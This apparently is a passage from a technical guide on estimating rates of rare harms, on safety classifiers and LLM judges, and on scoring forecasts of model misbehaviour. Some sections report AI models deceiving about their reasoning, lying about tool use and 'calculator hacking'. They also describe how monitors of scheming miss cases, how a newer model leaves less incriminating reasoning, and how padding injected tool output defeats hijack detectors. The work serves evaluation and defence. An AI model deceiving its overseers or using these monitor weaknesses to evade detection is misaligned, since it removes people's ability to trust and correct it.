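In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prefer prediction-powered inference to the Rogan-Gladen correction. The method takes the judge's flag rate and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and human labels on a smaller sample. They prove that its variance is lower when the human-labelled cases are a random sample, a condition that a team breaks if it labels only flagged messages. Lee and colleagues object that the method is also biased if the base rate differs between the labelled sample and traffic, while the Rogan-Gladen correction still works as long as H and F stay the same.

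Neither method gains much from the filter in the running example. The best-tuned version of prediction-powered inference would reduce the variance by only 1.6% compared with using the human labels alone. The reduction equals the square of the Matthews correlation, which is low because most flags are false. The filter is far more useful for choosing which messages to label, since reviewing its 5,090 flags turns up 90 harmful messages, while 5,090 random messages would probably include one or none.

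### When the correction makes things worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a corrected comparison can be further from the truth than an uncorrected one. The correction divides by H − F (Youden's J), which is small for a weak judge, so any error in the numerator grows. The risk is greatest when an evaluator uses one set of human labels to correct the results for two models.

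In one of Fiedler's tests, two AI judges graded biology answers from the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
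| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared labels, the correction increased the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large as judge and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4 31B. Both estimates had the wrong sign, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. With separate labels, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful, and one ran from −63.5 to +52.8. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct sign, but its estimate of the lead was about three times too large.

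The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference between the two, before trusting a correction. But passing this check doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On mathematics questions, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance and the models were nearly tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

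A safety filter can have a high J and still be vulnerable to the same mistake. Suppose the false positive rate in the running example rises from 0.50% to 0.52% after a model update, and the team keeps using the old figure. The corrected prevalence estimate will more than triple, from 0.010% to 0.032%, even though users are sending no more harmful messages. Shire and Kim found much larger changes after updates.

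Pinterest usually reports its uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. In the running example, the false positive rate is 98% of the flag rate, so the correction is badly needed, but the corrected estimate is extremely sensitive to errors in F.

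### A judge that flagged nothing

The correction fails if the classifier never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, with an AI judge checking its conversations for defects. The automatic gate flagged none of the 100 simulated conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With y = 0, the formula gives −F/(H − F), which is zero or negative for any classifier better than chance.

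The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of the 220 conversations in one batch. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders, and the judge labelled 113 of them "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The gate didn't use these scores anyway, because it was set to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. Its 0% flag rate therefore did not measure quality. The reviewers discovered this by reading conversations that the gate had passed.

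Zhang and colleagues also consider a gate that flags more often. If it flagged 10% of conversations, caught about 20% of defective ones and raised no false alarms, about half of all conversations would be defective. They present this only as an illustration, because they hadn't measured the false positive rate and their 20% is a share of recurring defect patterns, not of conversations.

Human reviewers can also miss defects. When two people independently checked 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. A hit rate measured against one reviewer's labels doesn't count the defects that reviewer missed.

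### OpenAI's deception monitor for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and looks for responses that misrepresent that reasoning or the model's actions. On conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal test set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, it had 81% precision and 84% recall.

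Someone might conclude that 81% of the flagged responses in traffic were deceptive. But precision depends on the share of deceptive cases in the dataset, which the card doesn't give. Call that share s. A precision of 81% means 19 false alarms for every 81 hits, so

F(1 − s) = (19/81) × 0.84s

F = 0.197 × s/(1 − s)

If half the dataset was deceptive, the monitor's false positive rate on it was 19.7%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged at least 19.7% of gpt-5-thinking's traffic, over nine times as much as it did. Even if every flag in traffic was false, the false positive rate there was only about 2.1%. The dataset could have a rate that low only if at most 9.6% of it was deceptive. Otherwise, its non-deceptive conversations were harder to classify than those in traffic.

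Even if the first explanation is right, the answer depends heavily on the exact share:

| Deceptive share of the dataset | False positive rate | Deceptive share of gpt-5-thinking's responses | Precision in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 7% |

If the harmless conversations were harder to classify than those in traffic, the dataset is even less useful for estimating precision in traffic. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of positive cases than traffic does, so that difference is at least as plausible an explanation.

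The comparison between the two models is more reliable. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the F in the numerator and leaves (4.8% − 2.1%)/(H − F). With a recall of 84%, the difference is between 3.2 and 3.3 percentage points for any possible false positive rate. But this assumes that the monitor makes errors at the same rates on both models, and that assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test.

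Labels from traffic would remove most of the doubt. Suppose reviewers checked 200 random flagged responses from gpt-5-thinking and found 162 deceptive ones. Precision in traffic would then be 81%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 86%, so at least about 1.6% of all responses would be deceptive. The reviewers could test recall by labelling unflagged responses. If recall was 84%, they would find about 10 deceptive responses in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones. Labelling that many is manageable, and it would be enough because this kind of deception is much more common than the harm in the running example.

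### How many cases are enough

A hit rate from a small test set is less certain than it looks. Suppose a filter catches 18 of 20 harmful cases. The simplest textbook interval, H ± 1.96√(H(1 − H)/n), runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

[H + z²/2n ± z√(H(1 − H)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval for the filter's recall is about 70% to 97%. If the filter then had 90 confirmed hits in traffic, it could have missed as few as 3 harmful messages or as many as 39. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 140 harmful cases.

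Published recall figures for severe misbehaviour often come from samples this small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor of coding agents had 97.6% recall on just 21 real transcripts at the second-highest severity level. The monitor classified each transcript 10 times, so the figure is 205 correct classifications out of 210, but the repeated runs only measure how consistent the monitor is on those 21 transcripts. Even if it had caught all 21, the Wilson interval for its recall would start at about 85%. On another 63 transcripts that were borderline cases for that level, recall was 69%.

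In the later card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes some monitoring results as highly uncertain because they rest on two to five positive cases. It also warns that error bars can be misleadingly small when the monitor caught none of them. The error bars come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original cases. If the monitor caught none of those cases, recall is zero in every new sample, so the bootstrap shows no variation.

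When an evaluator observes no events at all, there is a simple upper limit. If an event has probability r in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r, so r is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. With no events in n trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

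To show that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. With one false alarm, the evaluator needs about 4,750 cases, and with two, about 6,300. These are minimums, and a filter that meets this target can easily fail a test this small. If its true rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 cases. For the filter to have about an 80% chance of passing, the test would need around 19,500 cases and allow up to 12 false alarms.

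The cases also have to be independent, because 3,000 prompts made from 100 templates may provide little more information than 100 independent prompts. Even a false positive rate just below 0.1% would give the filter in the running example a precision of only about 8%.

The rule of three also limits what a team can conclude from finding no misses. If 10,000 random unflagged messages contain no harmful ones, up to 0.03% of unflagged messages could still be harmful. That would mean about 300 misses in the million messages and a hit rate of 23%. The score-weighted sample gives a looser limit for low-scoring messages, because only half of its labels went to them. If those 5,000 messages contain no misses, there could still be up to about 590 among all the low-scoring messages.

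### What zero alerts can show

The rule of three applies to alerts as well, but only a known hit rate can turn a limit on alerts into a limit on harm. A harmful case raises an alert with probability H, so harmful cases produce alerts at a rate of Hp. If there are no alerts in n cases, Hp is below about 3/n, and therefore

p < 3/(nH)

Suppose a filter raises no alerts in a million messages. If its hit rate is 90%, the upper limit on the base rate is about 3 in a million. If its hit rate is 1%, the limit rises to 300 in a million, which is three times the base rate in the running example. If the hit rate could be zero, the absence of alerts sets no upper limit on the base rate.

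SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents checked tens of millions of internal sessions over five months, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. Ten million independent sessions without such an alert would put the true rate of such behaviour below about one in 3 million if recall was 90%, but only below one in 33,000 if recall was 1%. According to the GPT-5.6 card, only synthetic tests have triggered that level, so recall can't be measured on real cases.

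OpenAI estimated how well the GPT-5.5 monitor would handle misbehaviour that its developers hadn't anticipated. It removed each known category from the monitor's instructions, then ran the monitor on examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. People mainly review levels 3 and 4, so they would probably have missed more than half of these cases.

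The same limit applies when auditors search a sample for new kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 conversations. They note that coverage also depends on the audit's sensitivity.

Recall can also change with the model being monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so recall measured on the older model may overstate recall on the newer one.

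## Scoring predicted probabilities and forecast rates of harm

Some classifiers give each message a probability of harm, and some developers forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Evaluators can score both kinds of forecast without a threshold by comparing the predicted probability or rate with what happened.

### Two scores for a probability

Let f be the forecast probability that a message is harmful, and let x be 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared error:

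Brier score = average of (f − x)²

The logarithmic score is the average of −ln f for harmful messages and −ln(1 − f) for harmless ones, where f is the forecast probability that the message is harmful. A perfect forecast gets 0 on both the logarithmic score and the Brier score. Higher scores are worse, though some papers reverse the signs or double the Brier score.

Either score can become a skill score, with S for the forecast's score and S_ref for the score of a reference forecast:

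skill = 1 − S/S_ref

The usual reference forecast gives every message the base rate, which meteorologists call climatology. The table sums each score over the million messages in the running example, 100 of which are harmful. The filter gives each message it flags a probability equal to the true share of harmful messages among all those it flags, and does the same for the messages it passes.

| Forecast | Brier total | Brier skill | Log total | Log skill |
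|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every message | 100 | −0.0001 | infinite | minus infinity |
| 0.01% for every message | 99.99 | 0 | 1,021 | 0 |
| The filter: 1.8% if flagged, 0.001% if not | 98.4 | 0.016 | 577 | 0.43 |

A classifier that always forecasts a probability of zero gets an average Brier score of 0.0001, almost the same as one that always forecasts the base rate. Under the log score, its penalty becomes infinite after one harmful message, because ln 0 is minus infinity.

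The filter also looks less useful under the Brier score than under the log score. Its Brier skill, which equals its squared Matthews correlation, is only 0.016. This is because a flagged message has only a 1.8% chance of being harmful, which is far from 1. The log score depends on ratios, and the filter gives 90 harmful messages a probability 177 times the base rate. That improves the log score on each by ln 177, or about 5.2.

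Unlike average calibration error, both scores rank the filter above the base-rate forecast. If a classifier was trained on balanced data, its probabilities need to be corrected to the real base rate before either score is very informative.

### Why a score has to be proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of harm is q but reports f. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

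This is lowest when f = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. The same is true of the log score, because the slope of its expected value, (1 − q)/(1 − f) − q/f, is zero only at f = q. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper.

The average absolute error is not a proper score. If a message has probability q of being harmful and the classifier reports f, the expected error is q + f(1 − 2q), so when q is below one half, the best report is zero. A team that used this score to choose a classifier for a rare harm would favour one that gave every message a zero chance of being harmful.

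A small change can also make a proper score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows this for a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to avoid infinite penalties. When the true chance of harm is below 0.1%, forecasters get a better expected score by forecasting zero than by forecasting honestly. For example, if the true chance is 0.01%, the expected penalty is 0.00079 for the honest forecast and 0.00069 for a forecast of zero.

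Adjusting the forecast is safer than adjusting the score. Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1) after observing K events in N cases, so a behaviour that never appeared in 100,000 test conversations gets a forecast of about 0.0005% instead of zero.

### The dispute over the Brier score for rare events

In *The problem with the Brier score* (2004), Jewson argued that meteorologists should stop using the score. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 25%. Jewson thought this was plainly wrong, because a forecaster who says 0% has called a fairly common event impossible, while one who says 25% has only overestimated its probability. Jewson recommended comparing forecasts by likelihood, which ranks them in the same order as the log score.

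*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that, on average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability. Its example uses a true probability of 0.1%, similar to one estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, just before one struck in 2009. For a harm with a base rate of 0.01%, a forecast of zero would score better on average than a forecast of 0.021%.

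Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, made a more theoretical case for the log score. He required that scores add up, depend only on what was observed, and be strictly proper. Only the log score meets all three requirements. For a single yes-or-no event, though, the second requirement can't exclude the Brier score, because it equals (1 − the probability given to what happened)². For a safety filter, the case for the log score therefore has to depend more on how the two scores treat small probabilities.

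Benedetti also showed that the Brier score is a second-order approximation of the log score. One way to see this is to compare the average penalty for forecasting f when the true chance is q. The Brier penalty is (f − q)², and the log penalty is roughly

(f − q)² / (2q(1 − q))

The approximation is good when f is within about 10% of q, but it fails for larger relative errors, which are easy to make when q is tiny. The next table gives the expected total penalty over a million messages for giving every message the same wrong probability when the true chance is 0.01%.

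| Forecast | Error | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Calls harm impossible | 0.01 | infinite |
| 0.001% | Ten times too low | 0.008 | 140 |
| 0.02% | Twice too high | 0.01 | 31 |
| 0.1% | Ten times too high | 0.81 | 670 |

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that the Brier score penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same absolute size equally. When a harm is rare, its true rate is close to zero, so even the worst possible underestimate, a forecast of zero, gets only the same penalty as a forecast of double the true rate. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses the log score partly because it is more sensitive to small probabilities.

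That sensitivity is also the main objection to the log score. Serafini and colleagues note that a few observations can have too much influence on likelihood-based comparisons of earthquake forecasts. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) compared prediction methods using both the log score and the Brier score. The log score had much wider error bars for methods that often made extreme predictions, but the two scores led to largely the same conclusions.

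The infinite penalty is a limited problem because it applies only to wrong forecasts of exactly zero or one. A classifier that gives a harmful message a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful receives a penalty of 20.7, a little more than twice the 9.2 for forecasting the base rate. Teams should still check that their software doesn't round small probabilities to zero.

A different objection, from CAWCR, is that squared-error scores harshly penalise deliberate overforecasting, which may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. But every strictly proper score penalises exaggerated probabilities. A team worried about misses can instead report the probabilities it believes and lower its threshold for acting on them.

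Mathematics alone can't settle the dispute. Serafini and colleagues think the choice should fit the task, and Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, still calls choosing an optimal evaluation rule subjective. But at a base rate of 0.01%, the Brier score barely distinguishes the running filter from no filter, so a team that reports it should report the log score too.

### The forecaster's dilemma

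If people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, although the scientists won their appeal.

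They demonstrate this with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. A second forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes |
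|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst across all outcomes but the best when only the extreme ones are counted. Extreme outcomes usually involve a large amount of unpredictable noise, so even perfect forecasts look too low afterwards. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict, and it disappears when the predictable part of the outcome is large enough.

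The log score is proper, but selecting cases by their outcome makes it improper. Lerch and colleagues cite a general result for weighted scores, which is simple for a yes-or-no event. If an evaluator gives harmful cases w times as much weight as harmless ones, the forecast with the best expected score is

f = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If harmful cases are weighted 100 times as heavily as harmless ones and the true chance of harm is 0.01%, the forecast that scores best is 0.99%, almost 100 times too high. If harmless cases have no weight, the forecast that scores best is always 100%.

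A company that judges its filter only on known incidents can end up preferring a worse one. Suppose it looks up the probabilities its filter gave the 100 harmful messages in the running example. The filter gave 90 of them 1.8% and the other ten 0.001%, so it looks bad, although those probabilities were accurate. A rival that gives every message a 90% chance of being harmful would have a better Brier score on the incidents, 0.01 against 0.97. Over all the messages, the filter would have the better score, about 0.0001 against 0.81.

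A team can still use known incidents to estimate the hit rate, within the limits of verification bias, but it shouldn't choose between filters based on incidents alone.

Splitting all the cases into harmful and harmless ones and checking the probabilities in each group still biases the evaluation. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows this with the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. On days of unusually high demand, a well-calibrated forecast will appear to have been too low.

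Sorting cases by the forecast, as in an ordinary calibration check, avoids the bias. For outcomes on a scale, such as severity, Lerch and colleagues also describe weighted scores that emphasise extremes and are still proper. These scores again rank the perfect forecaster first. But in most of the paper's simulations, tests based on the weighted scores were no better at identifying the better forecast than tests based on the ordinary log score.

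### Forecasting a new model's misbehaviour

In June 2026, OpenAI reported a test of whether a developer can forecast rates of misbehaviour before releasing a model. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader labels the replies, and the share labelled with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model. The method therefore forecasts how often the grader will flag misbehaviour, and a fault in the grader could affect both the forecast and the rate measured after release.

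The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the study excluded business customers and conversations with attachments. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate, sexual content, invented facts and lies about tool use.

Replaying real conversations has an advantage over ordinary safety tests, because models can often detect a test and may behave differently in one. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was an evaluation, it answered yes for 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

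Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler baselines. The challenging-prompts baseline uses OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. For each category, they fitted a line to the test results and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to convert a test result into a forecast rate. This baseline covers only the nine categories with such tests. The persistence baseline assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

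The first test was whether each forecast got the direction of change right. Across three model releases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the baseline, which used the challenging prompts, in seven (54%). Three of the baseline's six errors were for extremism, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any test prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the baseline in 16.

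For GPT-5.4, they also scored the forecast rates, using the log score. If a category has a forecast rate f and appears K times in N replies, its score is

−[K ln f + (N − K) ln(1 − f)] / N

They averaged the difference between two forecasts' scores over the categories. To calculate the p-value, they reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination and counted how often the resulting average favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the original average did.

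They registered forecasts before the release, then replaced them afterwards with forecasts from an improved simulation, which they froze before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected errors in both baselines, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against challenging prompts | p-value against persistence |
|---|---|---|
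| Before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Improved simulation, outcomes unseen | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Baselines corrected, outcomes seen | 0.047 | 0.66 |

In the final version, the simulation beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories and persistence in 11 of 20, but its average score was slightly worse than persistence's. Williams and colleagues do not count the p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, even though it is below the usual 0.05 threshold, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the results.

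The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Persistence would have predicted 11.0. The main cause was probably a difference in setup between the simulation and the live service. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the mismatch with the live rates remained. They estimate that without differences in setup, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

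The choice of score matters here too. Based on the published rates, and relative to persistence, this error is 57% as serious as the one on invented facts under the log score, but would be less than 2% as serious under the Brier score. For invented facts, the simulation predicted 127 cases and the real rate was 322.

The study also tested whether simulation would reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but it is only one example of a fairly common misbehaviour.

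### Why the reference forecast changes the verdict

Both results are correct, but they compare the simulation with forecasts of very different quality. In the published figures for the nine categories that the challenging prompts cover, the simulation's total log score is 55 points per 100,000 replies ahead of the challenging prompts, but only 3 points ahead of persistence. Persistence must therefore have beaten the challenging prompts by about 52 points. A reader who saw only the first comparison would credit the simulation with a lead, most of which could be had by copying the previous model's rates.

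A high correlation can be misleading for the same reason. Over 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. But some categories are about 100 times as common as others, and most stay common or rare from one model to the next, so persistence also correlates well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence.

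Persistence was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. But persistence would have badly underestimated lying about tools, which rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, while the simulation predicted 198. Persistence also can't predict a behaviour that no earlier model has shown.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation had a smaller error than persistence in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. They selected these categories by how much the rates changed, which nobody knows before a release. This selection is a mild case of the forecaster's dilemma, and it works against persistence, which always predicts no change. The simulation had the smaller error in only three of the other nine categories.

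Common behaviours dominate the average over all 20 categories. Invented facts alone put the simulation 100 points per 100,000 replies behind persistence, more than its total deficit of 65. The simulation's forecast for extremism was closer than persistence's, but this gained it only 1.4 points. A company that cares more about extremism than about invented facts should compare the scores category by category.

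No score removes the need for a reference forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008) that an average of scores for individual forecasts can't be both proper and equitable. An equitable score gives all constant forecasts the same expected score, while a proper score has to favour those closer to the truth. Under a proper score, forecasters with no skill therefore get different scores, so the same forecast can have positive skill against one of them and negative skill against another.

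In the running example, always forecasting zero has a Brier skill of −0.0001 relative to the base rate. Its skill is 0.5 relative to a forecast that flags 100 random messages with complete certainty, even though always forecasting zero identifies no harmful messages. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest either requiring a forecast to beat the best available unskilled forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and listing the scores side by side. For a new version of an AI model, that list should include the score of a persistence forecast.

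### Forecasting beyond the test sample

Replaying a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million. If a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test prompt by measuring how close it came to causing a failure.

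A model's answers vary, so even a prompt that it normally refuses may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, more cheaply, by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. They then forecast how high the largest elicitation probability will be in a much bigger set of prompts:

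1. Measure the elicitation probability, r, of each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert each one to −ln(−ln r), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest values and fit a straight line to them against ln n, where a value that one prompt in n exceeds has the position n.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In this invented case, −ln r falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. The straight line implies that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts:

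| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

The researchers can use the same line to forecast what share of prompts will exceed a given risk, or the chance of at least one harmful answer overall. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

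Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be, mostly for Claude 3-series models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

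That was still better than assuming that the converted values follow a normal distribution, which gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The normal curve also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates before a release. The gap in average error was wider for the share of prompts above a given risk, at about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the straight line and 3.3 to 4.0 for the normal curve.

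Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for a useful answer. A smaller, more realistic test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

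All of this assumes that the tail keeps its shape, so that the line through the ten riskiest test prompts also fits untested prompts. Statistical theory gives some reason to expect this for large samples from a single source, and many, but not all, of the tails that Jones and colleagues measured were roughly straight. With only ten points, a different sample can also give a noticeably different line.

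The assumption is weakest for prompts from attackers. If one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works every time, a sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including it, and the other prompts contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they didn't test how well the method works against attackers who adapt to the model. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas a widely used model may get billions a day.

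To find rare failures more directly, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for the resulting bias, much as Pinterest does to measure prevalence. They cite Chowdhury and colleagues' *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) and Angell and colleagues' *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) among the work to build on. They warn that this may still miss failures that arise from a new model's added abilities, if nothing in the old conversations would make the model use them.

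## Reporting results on a rare harm

Most of the misreadings covered so far happen because a publisher left out a number it had or could have collected. A report on a filter for a rare harm needs seven items, which fit on about a page for each category of harm. If a team hasn't measured one of them, it should write "not measured" so that readers don't assume the result was good.

### The checklist

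1. The four counts, for each category of harm, at the threshold in use. If the harmful and harmless cases come from separate datasets, give hits and misses for one and false alarms and correct negatives for the other. The counts prevent readers from taking a high pooled score as evidence that the filter works on every harm. They also let readers calculate whichever score they prefer.

2. How the team chose the test cases. State where the harmful and harmless cases came from, what share was harmful, whether anyone picked them for being difficult, and whether the team set the threshold on the same data. This prevents readers from taking an error rate on the test as the error rate in real traffic.

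3. The hit rate at a stated false positive rate, with intervals for both and the unit they refer to, such as messages or conversations. This prevents comparisons between filters at mismatched thresholds, and stops readers from treating small differences as real. For example, 18 hits out of 20 looks better than 16 out of 20, but the 95% intervals overlap widely.

4. Precision and false alarms per hit over a range of base rates. The range should include the team's best estimate for its own traffic, and rates ten times higher and lower. Without it, readers may take the precision on an enriched test set as the chance that a flag in real traffic is correct.

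5. A skill score, with its reference named. The reference might be random flagging, no filter or the previous version of the filter. Naming it prevents readers from crediting a new filter with success that the old one already had.

6. The source of the labels. Say whether people or a model labelled the cases, under what policy, how often two labellers agreed, and whether they could see the filter's decision. Otherwise readers may mistake agreement with a grader for being right.

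7. The rate of harm that could have gone undetected. Give the number of unflagged cases that people checked, what they found, and the highest rate of missed harm that fits the result. This prevents readers from taking an absence of alerts as an absence of harm.

### Two other sets of recommendations

The October 2026 study *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* ends with seven recommendations, most of which overlap with the checklist.

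| The study's recommendation | Closest checklist item |
|---|---|
| Report AUROC, average precision adjusted for the base rate, and precision at a fixed threshold, at stated attack rates and with intervals | 3 and 4 |
| Describe the mix of harmless cases behind every precision figure, and give error rates for each kind of harmless case and attack | 1 and 2 |
| Report what share of the tool calls in the test used tools seen in training, and include a test with many new tools | 2, in part |
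| Set thresholds without the test data, and report how they behave on each test set (the study also advises a training method for coping with new tools) | 2 and 3 |
| Include a simple detector that reads only the text, and change the cues that an attacker controls | 5, in part |
| When testing a detector on a second benchmark, also train one on that benchmark for comparison | None |
| Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using the decision rule they come with | 3 |

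Two of the additions matter a lot for agents. The study's simpler detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, and the attacker writes part of that text. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the hit rate of the combined logistic regression fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and that of a small neural network fell from 68.2% to zero. They didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent, but reporting only the 77.1% would have hidden a serious weakness.

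The comparison detector helps explain poor results on a second benchmark. Detectors trained on the first benchmark ranked sessions from the second no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on the second benchmark, so most of them could learn the task, but what they learned from the first benchmark did not transfer to the second.

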